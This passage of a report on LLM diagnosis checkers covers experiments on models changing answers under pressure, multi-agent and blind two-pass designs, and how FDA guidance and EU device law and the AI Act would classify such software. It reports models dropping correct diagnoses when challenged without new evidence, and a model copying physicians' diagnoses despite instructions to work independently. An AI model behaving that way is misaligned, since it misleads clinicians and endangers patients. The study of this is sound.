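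None of this pressure contained new evidence, so a model that never changed its answer would have earned a perfect score. Xiao and colleagues ran a separate test of whether models correct their mistakes when given valid evidence. A checker has to pass both tests, because it should withdraw its suggestion if the clinician replies that last night's scan showed no clot.

Asking a model to reconsider without giving it new information seems to make it less accurate. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* cites an evaluation in which researchers asked ten models "Are you sure?" and the models changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse.

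### Teams of models, with and without a devil's advocate

Dividing the work among several copies of a model doesn't remove the problem. In *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions*, Liu, Mehta and colleagues (2026) simulated consultations entirely with copies of GPT-4.1, which played the doctor, patient, specialist, laboratory and a human adviser. The adviser gave the doctor a hint just after the doctor's leading diagnosis had shifted sharply.

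The simulated doctor was right in 50% of cases without a hint, in 60% after a correct hint with reasons, and in 48% after a wrong hint. Wrong hints also led to more tests and more disagreement with the specialist. Correct hints made the doctor more likely to finish early, sometimes without consulting the specialist.

When the adviser's hints imitated nine human biases, such as overconfidence and anchoring, accuracy ranged from 44% to 52%. Each of the 50 cases accounts for two percentage points, so the study is too small to rank the biases. The abstract reports a maximum harm of 6% from wrong or biased hints, but in a further set of 25 cases, a wrong hint during the patient interview lowered accuracy from 60% to 32%. Some of the other percentages, such as 55.6%, cannot come from the 25 cases that the paper describes. The study supports the finding that a wrong opinion can mislead a model,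 but it doesn't reliably estimate how often this happens.

Another design assigns one copy to disagree. *Thinking Like a Clinician* (Lv, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes DxChain, in which a "judge" first sorts the candidate diagnoses into confident, ambiguous and incorrect. For each ambiguous one, an "Angel" agent gathers supporting evidence, and a "Devil" agent looks for conflicting findings, faulty logic and overlooked alternatives. The judge then keeps, changes or drops the diagnosis. If the candidate were pneumonia, the Angel would cite the pain on breathing in, and the Devil would cite the swollen leg.

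Lv and colleagues tested DxChain on past hospital records, with no clinicians involved. On heart cases, it named the main diagnosis correctly 85% of the time, compared with 74% for the same model working alone. When the researchers added the parts one by one on 1,000 cases, a planning stage raised accuracy from 75.4% to 86.7%, and adding the debate left it at 86.3%, so the debate does not explain the gain. The debate did improve the match between the system's full list of diagnoses and the patient's actual list, raising one measure from 44.5 to 47.5 out of 100.

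These results are not encouraging for a diagnosis checker, which would mostly challenge the main diagnosis. The trigger is also a weakness, because a diagnosis that the judge wrongly labels "confident" never reaches the Devil, which amounts to premature closure. A checker could instead run the debate on every recorded diagnosis, but DxChain never received a clinician's diagnosis, so its results don't show how well that would work.

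### Keeping the model blind to the diagnosis

The surest way to stop a model from copying the clinician's working diagnosis is to withhold it. The model's agreement or disagreement then counts as separate evidence. Combining independent opinions can also improve accuracy. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, found that combining the diagnoses of physicians and language models gave the most accurate results.

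In at least one experiment, physicians worked with a model that never received their opinions. *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) used 82 hard endocrinology cases. Five junior specialists diagnosed the cases alone, then again after reading the model's output. Another three junior specialists and three residents had the output from the start.

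The model's first-choice diagnosis was right in 57% of cases, compared with 35% for junior specialists working alone. With its help, the five who had diagnosed first were right in 48% to 56% of cases, and the other six in 45% to 62%. The five corrected 35% to 47% of their initial errors.

The physicians who received the model's output late also ended up agreeing with it more closely than those who had it throughout, although UCLA Health's *Researchers pose five guiding questions to improve the use of artificial intelligence* suggests that delayed advice may let physicians engage more fully with a diagnosis. Huang and colleagues did not randomly assign the eleven physicians to the two groups, so individual habits could explain the difference.

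Hiding the clinician's reasoning from the model may also hide facts that appear nowhere else in the record, such as an old leg injury, and the model would then challenge diagnoses that the clinician had good reason to make.

Keeping a model blind to the working diagnosis is also difficult. Removing the word "pneumonia" from the diagnosis field does little if the record still contains an antibiotic order and a triage note reading "chest infection?". Software that summarises charts can add to the problem, and *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) tests whether such a model turns an unconfirmed diagnosis into an established one. If a checker reads the summary, the software has to remove the diagnosis from the chart before summarising it. The patient's own theory can also be a clue, but removing it would remove part of the history. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) evaluates how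 far patients' beliefs sway models.

### Two passes over the pneumonia case

A checker could run the model twice, first without the working diagnosis and then with it, to get both an independent opinion and one that draws on the clinician's knowledge. For the patient with recorded pneumonia and a swollen leg, this might work as follows.

1. The software removes the diagnosis, the antibiotic order and the triage nurse's guess from the record. It leaves the pain, the fast pulse, the swollen leg and the test results.
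2. The model lists possible diagnoses and says which findings each one leaves unexplained. The software saves this list. Pulmonary embolism comes first, because it could account for all three findings.
3. The software compares the list with the recorded diagnosis. If pneumonia had come first and left nothing important unexplained, the clinician would see no message.
4. Because the two differ, the model receives the full record, including the clinician's reasons. It has to say whether any fact that was missing from the first pass explains the leg or rules out a clot.
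5. The software drops the challenge if the model can point to such a fact, such as a scan that showed no clot. The clinician's confidence does not count as one. Otherwise, the clinician reads: "Pneumonia does not explain the swollen leg. Consider pulmonary embolism."

The rule in the last step matters because a model that gives in easily would lose the benefit of the first pass. We can estimate the loss using the first section's example of a clinic where 10% of diagnoses are wrong and the checker issued 60 right challenges and 90 false ones per 1,000 diagnoses. Suppose that the clinician's reasons change the model's answer in the second pass as often as the scripted arguments did in Lopez and colleagues' experiment, and that clinicians still accept half of the right challenges and a tenth of the false ones.

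| Model used in the second pass | Right challenges left | False challenges left | Share right | Net corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second pass | 60 | 90 | 40% | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | 33 | 12 | 73% | 15 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 56 | 66 | 46% | 22 |

GPT-4o would withdraw nearly every challenge, which would make the checker useless. GPT-5 with reasoning would keep almost all the correct challenges and remove about a quarter of the false ones. GPT-5 without reasoning would lose six of the 21 net corrections but issue only 45 challenges instead of 150. A clinic with severe alert fatigue might prefer the version without reasoning, especially if clinicians accept more challenges once most of them are correct.

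These figures are only a rough guide because the experiment used very hard cases and polished arguments, and its models read an expert's list before choosing a diagnosis. Requiring a new fact, as in step 5, might remove false challenges without losing so many correct ones, but only if the model follows the rule. The model in the teammate trial was clearly instructed to work independently and often failed to, so withholding the diagnosis is safer than telling the model to ignore it.

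Speed is another constraint, as it was at Penda. Reasoning made GPT-5 and Qwen3 much harder to sway, but it also slows a model down. The second pass runs only when the model and the clinician disagree, which would limit the delay to cases where it might be worthwhile.

Parts of the procedure have evidence behind them.

| Test | Live clinicians | Model gave a blind opinion | Model then considered another opinion |
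|---|---|---|---|
| Everett and colleagues, model first | Yes | Yes | Optional |
| Everett and colleagues, physician first | Yes | No | Yes |
| Huang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lopez and colleagues | No, scripted or saved answers | Yes | Yes, in separate runs |
| Xiao and colleagues | No, scripted | Yes | Yes, without new evidence |
| Liu and colleagues | No, written by a model | No, except in runs without hints | Yes |
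| Lv and colleagues | No | Yes | Only from other agents |

*AI Consilium* (2026) comes close to the full sequence using only models. On 190 cases, copies of a model gave independent opinions in different specialist roles, then wrote a joint report. The structured joint reports scored higher than the main specialist's earlier opinion on all five criteria, including factual grounding and coherence. Another model did the scoring, and the study did not include a clinician's working diagnosis.

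Nobody seems to have tested the full procedure, in which the clinician and the model each reach a diagnosis separately and the model then reconsiders before deciding whether to challenge the clinician's. The closest test with clinicians is the group in the teammate trial that saw the model's opinion first. The model formed that opinion without seeing the physician's and could then compare the two. But the physicians read the model's opinion before forming their own, so they had no working diagnosis for it to challenge.

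A hospital could start by running both passes on past patients whose final diagnosis is known, without showing clinicians the output. The most useful measure would be how many correct challenges the model drops in the second pass, since a clinician would never see those.

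## The FDA's 2026 guidance applied to a diagnosis checker

A company that wants to sell a diagnosis checker in the United States must first determine whether the software is legally a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices and reviews many of them before they go on sale, but software outside the legal definition doesn't need this review. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 excluded some clinical decision support (CDS) software from the definition, and the FDA calls this software non-device CDS.

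The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The FDA published this guidance on 6 January and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. The guidance does not bind companies or the FDA, but it shows which software the agency intends to regulate.

### The four criteria

Decision support is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

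1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from equipment that measures the body.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

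The FDA exercises enforcement discretion for some software that fails the third criterion, meaning it has said that it does not intend to enforce requirements that legally apply.

The table applies the criteria to six versions of a checker for the patient with recorded pneumonia, a swollen leg and a fast pulse. The first five rows ignore urgency and assume that the software shows the basis for its output well enough.

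| Version | Example | Likely status | Stated by the FDA or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained finding only | "The nurse recorded a swollen leg. The assessment does not mention it." | Non-device | Inferred from a similar drug alert |
| List of alternatives | "Also consider pulmonary embolism, pericarditis and heart failure." | Non-device | Stated for lists of diagnostic options |
| Single alternative | "Pneumonia does not explain the swollen leg. Consider pulmonary embolism." | Device, probably without enforcement discretion | Rule stated, application inferred |
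| Rejection of the diagnosis | "This is not pneumonia." | Device | Inferred |
| Analysis of the CT scan | "The scan shows a clot." | Device | Stated |
| Emergency use | Any message that names embolism | Device | Stated for time-critical software, inferred for embolism |

### What the checker can read

The pain, the swollen leg and the recorded diagnosis are all ordinary medical information. A pulse taken once at triage is too, because the FDA says that routine vital signs from separate encounters generally do not form a pattern. Repeated measurements can form one, and the FDA's examples of devices include software that analyses hourly pulse and oxygen readings from the record to spot patients who are getting worse. A ward checker that detected a rising pulse overnight would therefore probably fail the first criterion, even though any doctor could see the same numbers in the chart.

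A checker that analysed the CT scan itself would clearly be a device. The same rule covers software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, as Vara's does in Germany, and the image-reading part of the programs that compare scans with radiologists' reports. But the radiologist's written report counts as medical information, and so does summary output from legally marketed image software, so a checker could read "no clot seen" in a report and withdraw its challenge without failing the first criterion.

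The second criterion could be hard for an LLM to meet. The FDA expects "well-understood and accepted sources", such as guidelines and textbooks, to support the relevance of the information the software uses. A developer could easily show this for the link between a swollen leg and embolism, but it would be much harder if the model had learned that a certain phrase in nursing notes tends to precede that diagnosis.

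### Lists, single answers and enforcement discretion

The FDA reads the third criterion as covering software that informs or influences a clinician's decision without directing it. A list of options meets the criterion, even if the software ranks them, but a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive" does not. One device in the guidance ranks possible diagnoses from an image. The FDA faults it only on the first two criteria, so it meets the third under the agency's rule for reading its examples. A list like Isabel's should meet it as well.

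"Consider pulmonary embolism" names only one condition, and the word "consider" probably doesn't stop it from counting as a specific diagnostic output or directive. The FDA puts another of its device examples in that category, even though the device only identifies a "possible" irregular heart rhythm and recommends follow-up testing.

Enforcement discretion could cover software that gives a single answer, but only if no other option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the remaining criteria. The FDA's example is software that produces a differential diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. It may show several possibilities, or one "when alternative diagnoses are highly improbable", and the clinician has to review the output and make the final decision. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, slides from the FDA's webinar,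 class this example as failing the third criterion and qualifying for discretion.

The example fits a diagnosis checker poorly. The main alternative to embolism is pneumonia, which the clinician has just recorded, and a checker will often challenge that diagnosis while it is still plausible. In the first section's clinic with a 10% error rate, the recorded diagnosis was correct in 60% of the cases challenged, so it was not highly improbable. Discretion might apply if the checker waited until the evidence had nearly ruled out pneumonia, but by then the clinician would be less likely to need the challenge.

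The guidance has no test for what is "clinically appropriate", as the law firm Covington points out. It does not explain whether that is set by a guideline, the developer or the treating clinician, or how improbable the alternatives have to be. A company would have to choose its own threshold without knowing whether the FDA would accept it.

A simple way around the problem is for the checker to show two entries: "Pulmonary embolism: explains the pain, pulse and leg" and "Pneumonia: explains the pain and pulse". This is a ranked list, so it would seem to meet the third criterion, though it contains almost the same information as the challenge. The clinical drawback is that physicians may take seeing their own diagnosis on a list as confirmation, as Kourtidis and colleagues suspected. A list of several alternatives without pneumonia would avoid that, but the clinician would have to pick embolism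 out of it.

The wording "This is not pneumonia" is the most likely to fail under the guidance, because it replaces the clinician's judgement instead of adding to it. It also recommends nothing, so it probably can't qualify as the one clinically appropriate option.

### Whether the guidance covers contradicting a clinician

The guidance does not address software that disputes a clinician's diagnosis, as a diagnosis checker does. None of the 32 device functions described in Section V.C does this. In several examples elsewhere in the document, the software takes the recorded diagnosis as given and suggests treatments for it.

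The FDA's closest examples to a diagnosis checker are software that contradicts a clinician's order. Software that warns against prescribing certain beta-blockers to a patient with asthma is on the agency's list of non-device CDS, provided that it also meets the fourth criterion. So is software that flags a redundant test and advises cancelling it. The agency therefore does not seem to regard contradicting a clinician as a reason to regulate. But a challenge to a diagnosis cannot rely on a drug's label or a simple check for duplicates, as these alerts can.

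Two examples involving the heart drug digoxin suggest where the boundary lies. Software that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin is non-device CDS, but software that uses symptoms, a prior diagnosis and a blood level to judge whether a patient has digoxin poisoning, and indicates an antidote for those at high risk, is a device. The potassium alert shows a relevant result and leaves the doctor to interpret it. By analogy, a message that only pointed out the swollen leg would probably be exempt, though it would help only a clinician who knew what the swelling could mean.

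The guidance also lists as a non-device example software that gives clinicians a list of test and treatment orders for adults with pneumonia symptoms. Software that helps a clinician act on a suspicion of pneumonia could therefore be exempt, while software that checks whether the diagnosis is right might need FDA clearance. However, if the list included a scan for embolism, it would also help the clinician test for a different diagnosis, which is part of what a diagnosis checker does.

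### Urgent cases and the fourth criterion

The FDA does not consider software meant for a "critical, time-sensitive task or decision" to meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA also cites automation bias, which it divides into errors of commission (following wrong advice) and errors of omission (failing to act because the software gave no prompt). It believes urgency makes this bias worse.

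The guidance's examples of devices include software that detects a life-threatening condition, "such as stroke or sepsis", and alerts a professional. On its face, this example covers the sepsis alerts that American hospitals use, and the FDA's clearance of TREWS in April 2026 is consistent with that reading. The guidance does not mention pulmonary embolism, but software that alerts emergency department staff to it would almost certainly count as a device.

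Outside emergency departments the answer is less clear, because the FDA does not define "time-critical". It would use enforcement discretion for software that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or similar event, but not for software that predicts one in the next 24 hours. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, on a blog about FDA law, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) ask how the agency would treat software that falls between those two cases. The FDA also describes software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure as time-critical, which suggests it reads the term broadly. Suspected embolism usually calls for action the same day, so a checker that named it would probably fail the fourth criterion on a ward or in a family doctor's office too. Enforcement discretion would not help, because it applies only to software that meets the other criteria.

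The anaemia challenge in Kenya would have done better under the FDA's guidance, because it suggested several possible causes and the clinician had time to look into them. A company could more easily avoid regulation with a checker for slow conditions than with one for missed emergencies that kill people within hours.

The FDA has a reasonable case for treating urgent software as a device. A rushed clinician is less able to check a challenge to their diagnosis, and a false challenge can divert attention from the real emergency. Device status also means review rather than a ban, and evidence matters most for urgent software.

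But the agency's argument applies less well to a challenge than to other alerts. A clinician who has already recorded pneumonia has an independent opinion to compare with the software's, and can check the claim about the leg in seconds by looking. The guidance doesn't account for either point. It does permit "alternative approaches" that enable independent review, and it mentions usability testing, so a company could try to prove that clinicians have time to check a short challenge. It is doubtful that the FDA would accept this for an urgent condition.

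The FDA's discussion of omission errors also leaves a gap, because the criteria apply to recommendations. A checker that shows no warning can falsely reassure a clinician, who then has no recommendation to review.

### How a language model could show its basis

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by describing the software's purpose and its intended users and patients, listing the information it needs, and explaining in plain language how they built and tested it. The output should show the relevant facts about the patient and note anything missing or unexpected.

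Two of the device examples fail only on this criterion. One, trained on 100,000 cases, suggests follow-up after a mammogram, but doctors cannot see which information it used or which variables influenced its advice. The other ranks depression treatments using a database of studies. It fails because it doesn't provide the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient.

The guidance offers almost no help with LLMs. It mentions "AI/ML techniques" once, as an example of a method that a developer might summarise. Covington notes that the FDA presented the revision as being about AI but left open how it would treat products such as chatbots for clinicians.

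For a single challenge, an LLM could provide much of what the FDA wants. It could quote the nurse's note about the leg with the time of the entry, give the pulse, and link to the guideline passage that connects these findings with embolism. It could add that nobody has recorded how long the leg has been swollen. The clinician could then check each item without needing to understand how the model works. The FDA also wants developers to put the most important information first and avoid overload, which would suit a busy clinician.

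A good explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer. A clinician reading it could not tell, for example, whether the model had copied the physician's diagnoses, as it often did in the teammate trial. The fourth criterion seems to require a basis that the clinician can review, so verifiable facts may satisfy it even if the model reached its answer some other way. This is an inference, and the FDA could take a stricter view.

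The developer also has to describe the data behind the software, which is difficult if another company trained the model. In August 2026 the FDA suggested a voluntary file through which model developers would confidentially give the agency details such as where their training data came from. According to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies win clearance, the FDA asks what would make such a file useful given developers' "limited incentive to disclose". Even a complete file would not help a clinician review the software's challenge to a diagnosis, because only the FDA would see it.

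A more cautious design would use the LLM only to find facts in the notes and let a published rule for suspected embolism determine whether to issue a challenge. The clinician could then review the rule. Innolitics describes a similar structure in UpDoc, an LLM product that the FDA cleared as a device in December 2025, which has a conversational interface around a fixed protocol. But a fixed rule catches only the mismatches its authors anticipated, so this design gives up much of the reason for using an LLM.

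### The 2022 version and its critics

The previous guidance, from September 2022, was stricter about single answers. It classed software as a device if the software gave a clinician one specific output instead of a list, or a message that a patient "may exhibit signs" of a disease. Gonzalez and Newberger report that the FDA has deleted both statements. The FDA also moved its objection to time-critical software from the third criterion to the fourth, though some examples in the new guidance still cite both criteria.

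Senator Bill Cassidy, who now chairs the Senate health committee, had accused the FDA of disregarding Congress's intent, as Medtech Insight's *CDS Final Guidance Draws More Criticism, This Time From Congress* reports. Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) summarises the complaint as an objection to limits that are not in the statute. The statute does not require recommendations to come as a list, or classify all software for urgent decisions as a device. The rule on urgent software now has a better legal basis, because the fourth criterion requires independent review, which a clinician with no time cannot carry out.

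The FDA changed its enforcement policy for software that gives a single recommendation, but not its interpretation of the law. Gonzalez and Newberger see no clear reason for this, but point out that it lets the agency withdraw its enforcement discretion later. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, from Cooley, another law firm, describes such software as potentially non-device CDS. That is too generous, because the software still fails the third criterion. A company that relied on enforcement discretion could be selling an unauthorised device if the FDA changed its policy.

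Gonzalez and Newberger also criticise the FDA for making substantial changes without asking for public comment, and they warn that software offering risk scores or likely diagnoses could harm patients if nobody has properly validated it. This warning applies to checkers that show lists of possible diagnoses. A company with an exempt product does not have to show the FDA how often its suggestions are right, or how often clinicians abandon a correct diagnosis after reading them.

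Cooley's main objection concerns automation bias, for which the FDA cites only a 2004 paper from an aeronautics conference. The citation is weak, but later experiments support the concern because they found that wrong advice misleads doctors too. The claim that urgency makes the bias worse has less support, since Rosbach and colleagues got mixed results when they used a countdown.

### Developments later in 2026

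In July the FDA asked for evidence on how exempt software affects patient safety. The Cures Act requires a report on this every two years, and the agency's topics included alert fatigue, overreliance and oversight of software recommendations, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims (2026). Data on false challenges would be relevant to the request. In *AHA Responds to FDA Request for Input*, the American Hospital Association argues that software recommendations are only one of many inputs to a decision, and urges the FDA not to create barriers to adoption.

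In August the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which includes LLMs. The paper states that it is not guidance and proposes no change in policy. It ranks risk by how far the software directs or takes action and by how much harm a wrong output could do. MedTech Dive's example of the lowest-risk activity is a score for future heart risk. A message that prompts a clinician to scan for embolism would probably rank higher on both scales. Innolitics reports that the FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so softer wording might not lower the ranking.

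The FDA's discussion paper does not settle which generative AI functions are devices, as Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out. Covington thinks formal guidance could be months or years away. The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In one of them, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked the FDA not to use the word "device" for software outside the statutory definition.

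The U.S. House of Representatives' *Digital Health Screeners Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill from April, would rewrite the separate exemption for general wellness products but would not affect the four criteria for decision support. In September the FDA still listed the January guidance as its final version.

### What device status would require

The FDA sorts devices into class I (low risk), class II (moderate) and class III (high). A checker for embolism would most likely fall into class II. *FDA Sets New Rules for AI Software That Flags Possible Heart Conditions* (Blankenship, 2026) reports the closest recent precedent, the agency's September 2026 decision to put such software in class II. Companies usually bring a class II device to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which is how TREWS won clearance. If no similar device existed, the company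 would have to ask the FDA to create a new category through the De Novo route.

The company would have to test the finished checker, including its instructions and display, because the FDA evaluates the whole product, not just the underlying model. It would also need a quality management system, with documented design requirements and checks that the software meets them. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that a design change triggers fresh verification under these rules. An American company that kept rewriting its model's instructions, as Penda did, would have to document and test those changes, and some could need a new FDA submission. A predetermined change control plan, which the FDA approves in advance, can allow specified changes without a new submission.

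The August paper suggests what evidence the FDA might want for an LLM. The options include tests on past cases, silent runs alongside normal care, tests with actors playing patients, review by clinicians, and prospective studies. Innolitics' summary also lists tests for premature closure and automation bias. To measure how often clinicians defer to the tool's challenges, a company would need a study in which clinicians see them.

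Lenz reports that the agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a product before it is sold in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, though in her experience it has been reluctant to do so. For a diagnosis checker, this trade would make sense only if hospitals recorded each challenge, the clinician's response and the patient's final diagnosis. Otherwise the company could not tell a useful challenge from one that led a clinician to abandon a correct diagnosis.

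## European law applied to a diagnosis checker

A company that sells the same checker in the European Union cannot avoid regulation by showing a list of conditions instead of a single one. EU law has no equivalent of the American exemption for decision support whose basis a clinician can review. The wording of the message can still change the product's risk class, which determines how closely outsiders examine the product and whether the strictest part of the EU's AI Act covers it.

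### When software counts as a device

Regulation (EU) 2017/745, the EU's main law on medical devices, covers software that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. The label, instructions and marketing are evidence of that intention, so a company that advertises a checker as catching missed embolisms can't avoid the regulation by calling it an administrative tool.

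*Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), usually called MDCG 2019-11, explains how to apply this to software. It comes from the Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of member states' representatives. Under the guidance, software is a device if it does more with data than store, transmit or simply search it, does so for the benefit of individual patients, and has a medical purpose. The checker meets all three conditions when it compares a nurse's note about a swollen leg with a recorded diagnosis of pneumonia. A reference page listing the signs of embolism would not, because it isn't directed at any one patient.

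The guidance also names decision support, and it classes tools that combine general medical knowledge with a patient's own data to recommend a diagnosis or treatment as devices. Detection systems that provide information that "may suggest or exclude medical conditions" are also devices, and that wording fairly describes software that challenges a diagnosis. The harm the software could do affects only its class, not whether it is a device.

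The June 2025 revision did not change these tests, according to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026), a guide from a company that sells compliance templates. The revision put more emphasis on a clearly written intended purpose and expanded the advice on software made of several modules. That advice matters for a checker built into an electronic record system, because the checker is a device even when the rest of the system only stores and transfers notes and is not.

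### Rule 11 and the likely class

The Regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest risk to highest. Rule 11 puts software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions in class IIa by default. The class rises to IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to III if it could cause "death or an irreversible deterioration of a person's state of health".

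Taken literally, this would put an embolism checker in class III. A false challenge could lead a clinician to stop antibiotics in a patient with severe pneumonia, or to give an anticoagulant to someone who then bleeds. Either mistake could be fatal. But almost any software used for very sick patients could lead to a fatal mistake, and the guidance includes a more lenient table, in which the class also depends on how much the software contributes to the decision.

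| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Non-serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

Suspected pulmonary embolism is surely a critical condition. The message "Pneumonia does not explain the swollen leg. Consider pulmonary embolism" steers the clinician towards a test without making the diagnosis. It therefore seems to drive clinical management, so class IIb would be the most likely result. The nearest example in the guidance is an app that detects abnormal heartbeats and informs a physician. It belongs in class IIb if the information is meant to guide the physician's diagnosis.

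Other versions of the checker could end up in other classes. Every class in the next table is an inference.

| Version | Likely class | Nearest example in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Points out the swollen leg only | IIa | None |
| Lists several alternatives | IIa | Ranked list of chemotherapy options (IIa) |
| "Consider pulmonary embolism" | IIb | Heartbeat app (IIb) |
| "This is not pneumonia" | IIb or III | None |
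| Finds a clot on the CT scan | III | Image analysis to diagnose acute stroke (III) |
| Suggests causes of unexplained anaemia | IIa | None |

The table's chemotherapy example departs far from the literal rule, because choosing the wrong cancer drug could kill a patient. The Medical Device Coordination Group describes the table as illustrative, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. A company planning for class IIb would be wise to get an early opinion on whether its product belongs in class III.

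If several parts of the rules apply to a device, the strictest one determines its class. A general checker that comments on both anaemia and embolism would therefore take the class of its embolism function. The company could separate the two functions into modules and certify each in its own class, but it would have to show that they work safely together.

### What class IIb would require

A manufacturer can certify most class I software itself. For class IIa and above, the manufacturer needs a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state authorises to assess devices. For class IIb, the notified body checks the manufacturer's quality management system and examines the technical documentation of at least one representative device from each group of similar products.

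The company also needs clinical evidence. Under the Medical Device Coordination Group's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), a set of answers on how device law and the AI Act apply together, manufacturers should show that the software's output is accurate, reliable and clinically relevant. They have some freedom in choosing the method. The company might propose a test on past records, but a notified body would have good reason to ask for a study in which clinicians see the software's challenges.

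Device law also requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of errors in use, considering what users know and whether they need training. For a checker, those errors would include a clinician abandoning a correct diagnosis because the checker wrongly challenged it. Manufacturers must keep collecting safety data once the product is on sale.

### When the AI Act makes the checker high-risk

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, adds duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. A medical device that is itself an AI system is high-risk if a notified body has to assess it. In practice, that means class IIa and above, so even the version that only points out the swollen leg would probably be high-risk. The Medical Device Coordination Group explains that the device class decides whether the Act's high-risk rules apply, but being high-risk under the Act doesn't raise the device class.

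A hospital that built a checker for its own patients, as Penda did in Kenya, could stay outside the high-risk category under the same guidance. But the exception in device law applies only if the hospital justifies why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs and does not sell the software to others.

A high-risk system must meet requirements for risk management, training data, documentation, accuracy and cybersecurity. The manufacturer has to test it against measures and thresholds set in advance, which for a diagnosis checker could include a maximum share of false challenges. The system must also record events automatically. Penda's investigators could have settled their open question about the infant who died if they had had logs showing when each challenge reached the screen.

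### Article 14 and software that questions the clinician

Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. In the official text on EUR-Lex, the people responsible for oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, especially with systems that provide recommendations
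- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system safely

To understand the limits of a checker that looks only for clots, clinicians would need to know that the absence of a challenge is no evidence against a spinal abscess. They would also need some idea of how often its challenges are false, ideally at their own hospital.

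An override is simple to provide: the clinician needs a way to reject the challenge, keep "pneumonia" in the record and continue treatment. A checker that blocked the antibiotic order until the clinician changed the diagnosis would probably breach Article 14. Requiring a written reason for each rejection is a harder case, because it leaves the decision with the clinician but would add to the pressure to justify inaction that Patel objected to in sepsis alerts.

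Article 14 does not seem to require the software to agree with the clinician. The Medical Device Coordination Group writes that a system should be "responsive to the human operator", but a checker can leave its assessment unchanged and still let treatment go ahead. Some language models drop a correct diagnosis as soon as a clinician disagrees, and a manufacturer should not build in that weakness in the belief that it is legally required.

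No official text appears to settle whether Article 14 sets particular requirements for software that questions a human's judgment, so this is a matter of interpretation. The article was written for a person overseeing a machine, but a diagnosis checker also looks for mistakes made by the person who is supposed to oversee it. It still has to comply, because its high-risk status doesn't depend on whether its output matches the clinician's diagnosis.

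The harder problem is that Article 14 mentions relying too much on an output but not rejecting a correct one, as clinicians sometimes did with TREWS. One could argue that it covers both, because interpreting an output correctly includes recognising when it is right, and because oversight is meant to reduce risks to health, which ignored warnings fail to do. This reading is reasonable, but a manufacturer could satisfy the wording on automation bias even if clinicians routinely dismissed its checker's correct challenges.

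The official guidance offers little help, since its answers on oversight cover a stop button and surgical robots. According to the guidance, human intervention can be dangerous because stopping a highly autonomous robot at a critical point in an operation could put the patient at risk. That reasoning doesn't apply to a diagnosis, where the clinician can reject a challenge and reconsider it an hour later.

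The Act requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. A clinician who has settled on pneumonia will find it hard to judge whether the checker is malfunctioning or has found a real mistake, so a hospital could split this oversight. Clinicians would accept or reject individual challenges, and a separate team would compare those challenges with patients' final diagnoses.

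### What applies in December 2026

Most of these AI Act duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to apply in August 2027, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them by a year, citing delays to technical standards and national authorities. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026.

| Duty | Position in December 2026 |
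|---|---|
| Device law, including Rule 11 | Applies |
| Measures to support staff's AI literacy | Applies, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| Telling users that they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk requirements, including Article 14 | From 2 August 2028 |
| Hospitals' duties when using high-risk systems | From 2 August 2028 |

The AI literacy duty comes closest, among the AI Act's current rules, to addressing automation bias. Companies and hospitals must take steps to develop their staff's understanding of AI, but the amended text does not require them to guarantee any particular level.

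A company that lawfully sells a checker before the high-risk rules start can also keep selling the same product without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. This exemption may do little for the maker of an LLM-based checker, who might replace the underlying model every year. It also gives companies a reason to keep an old model when a better one is available.

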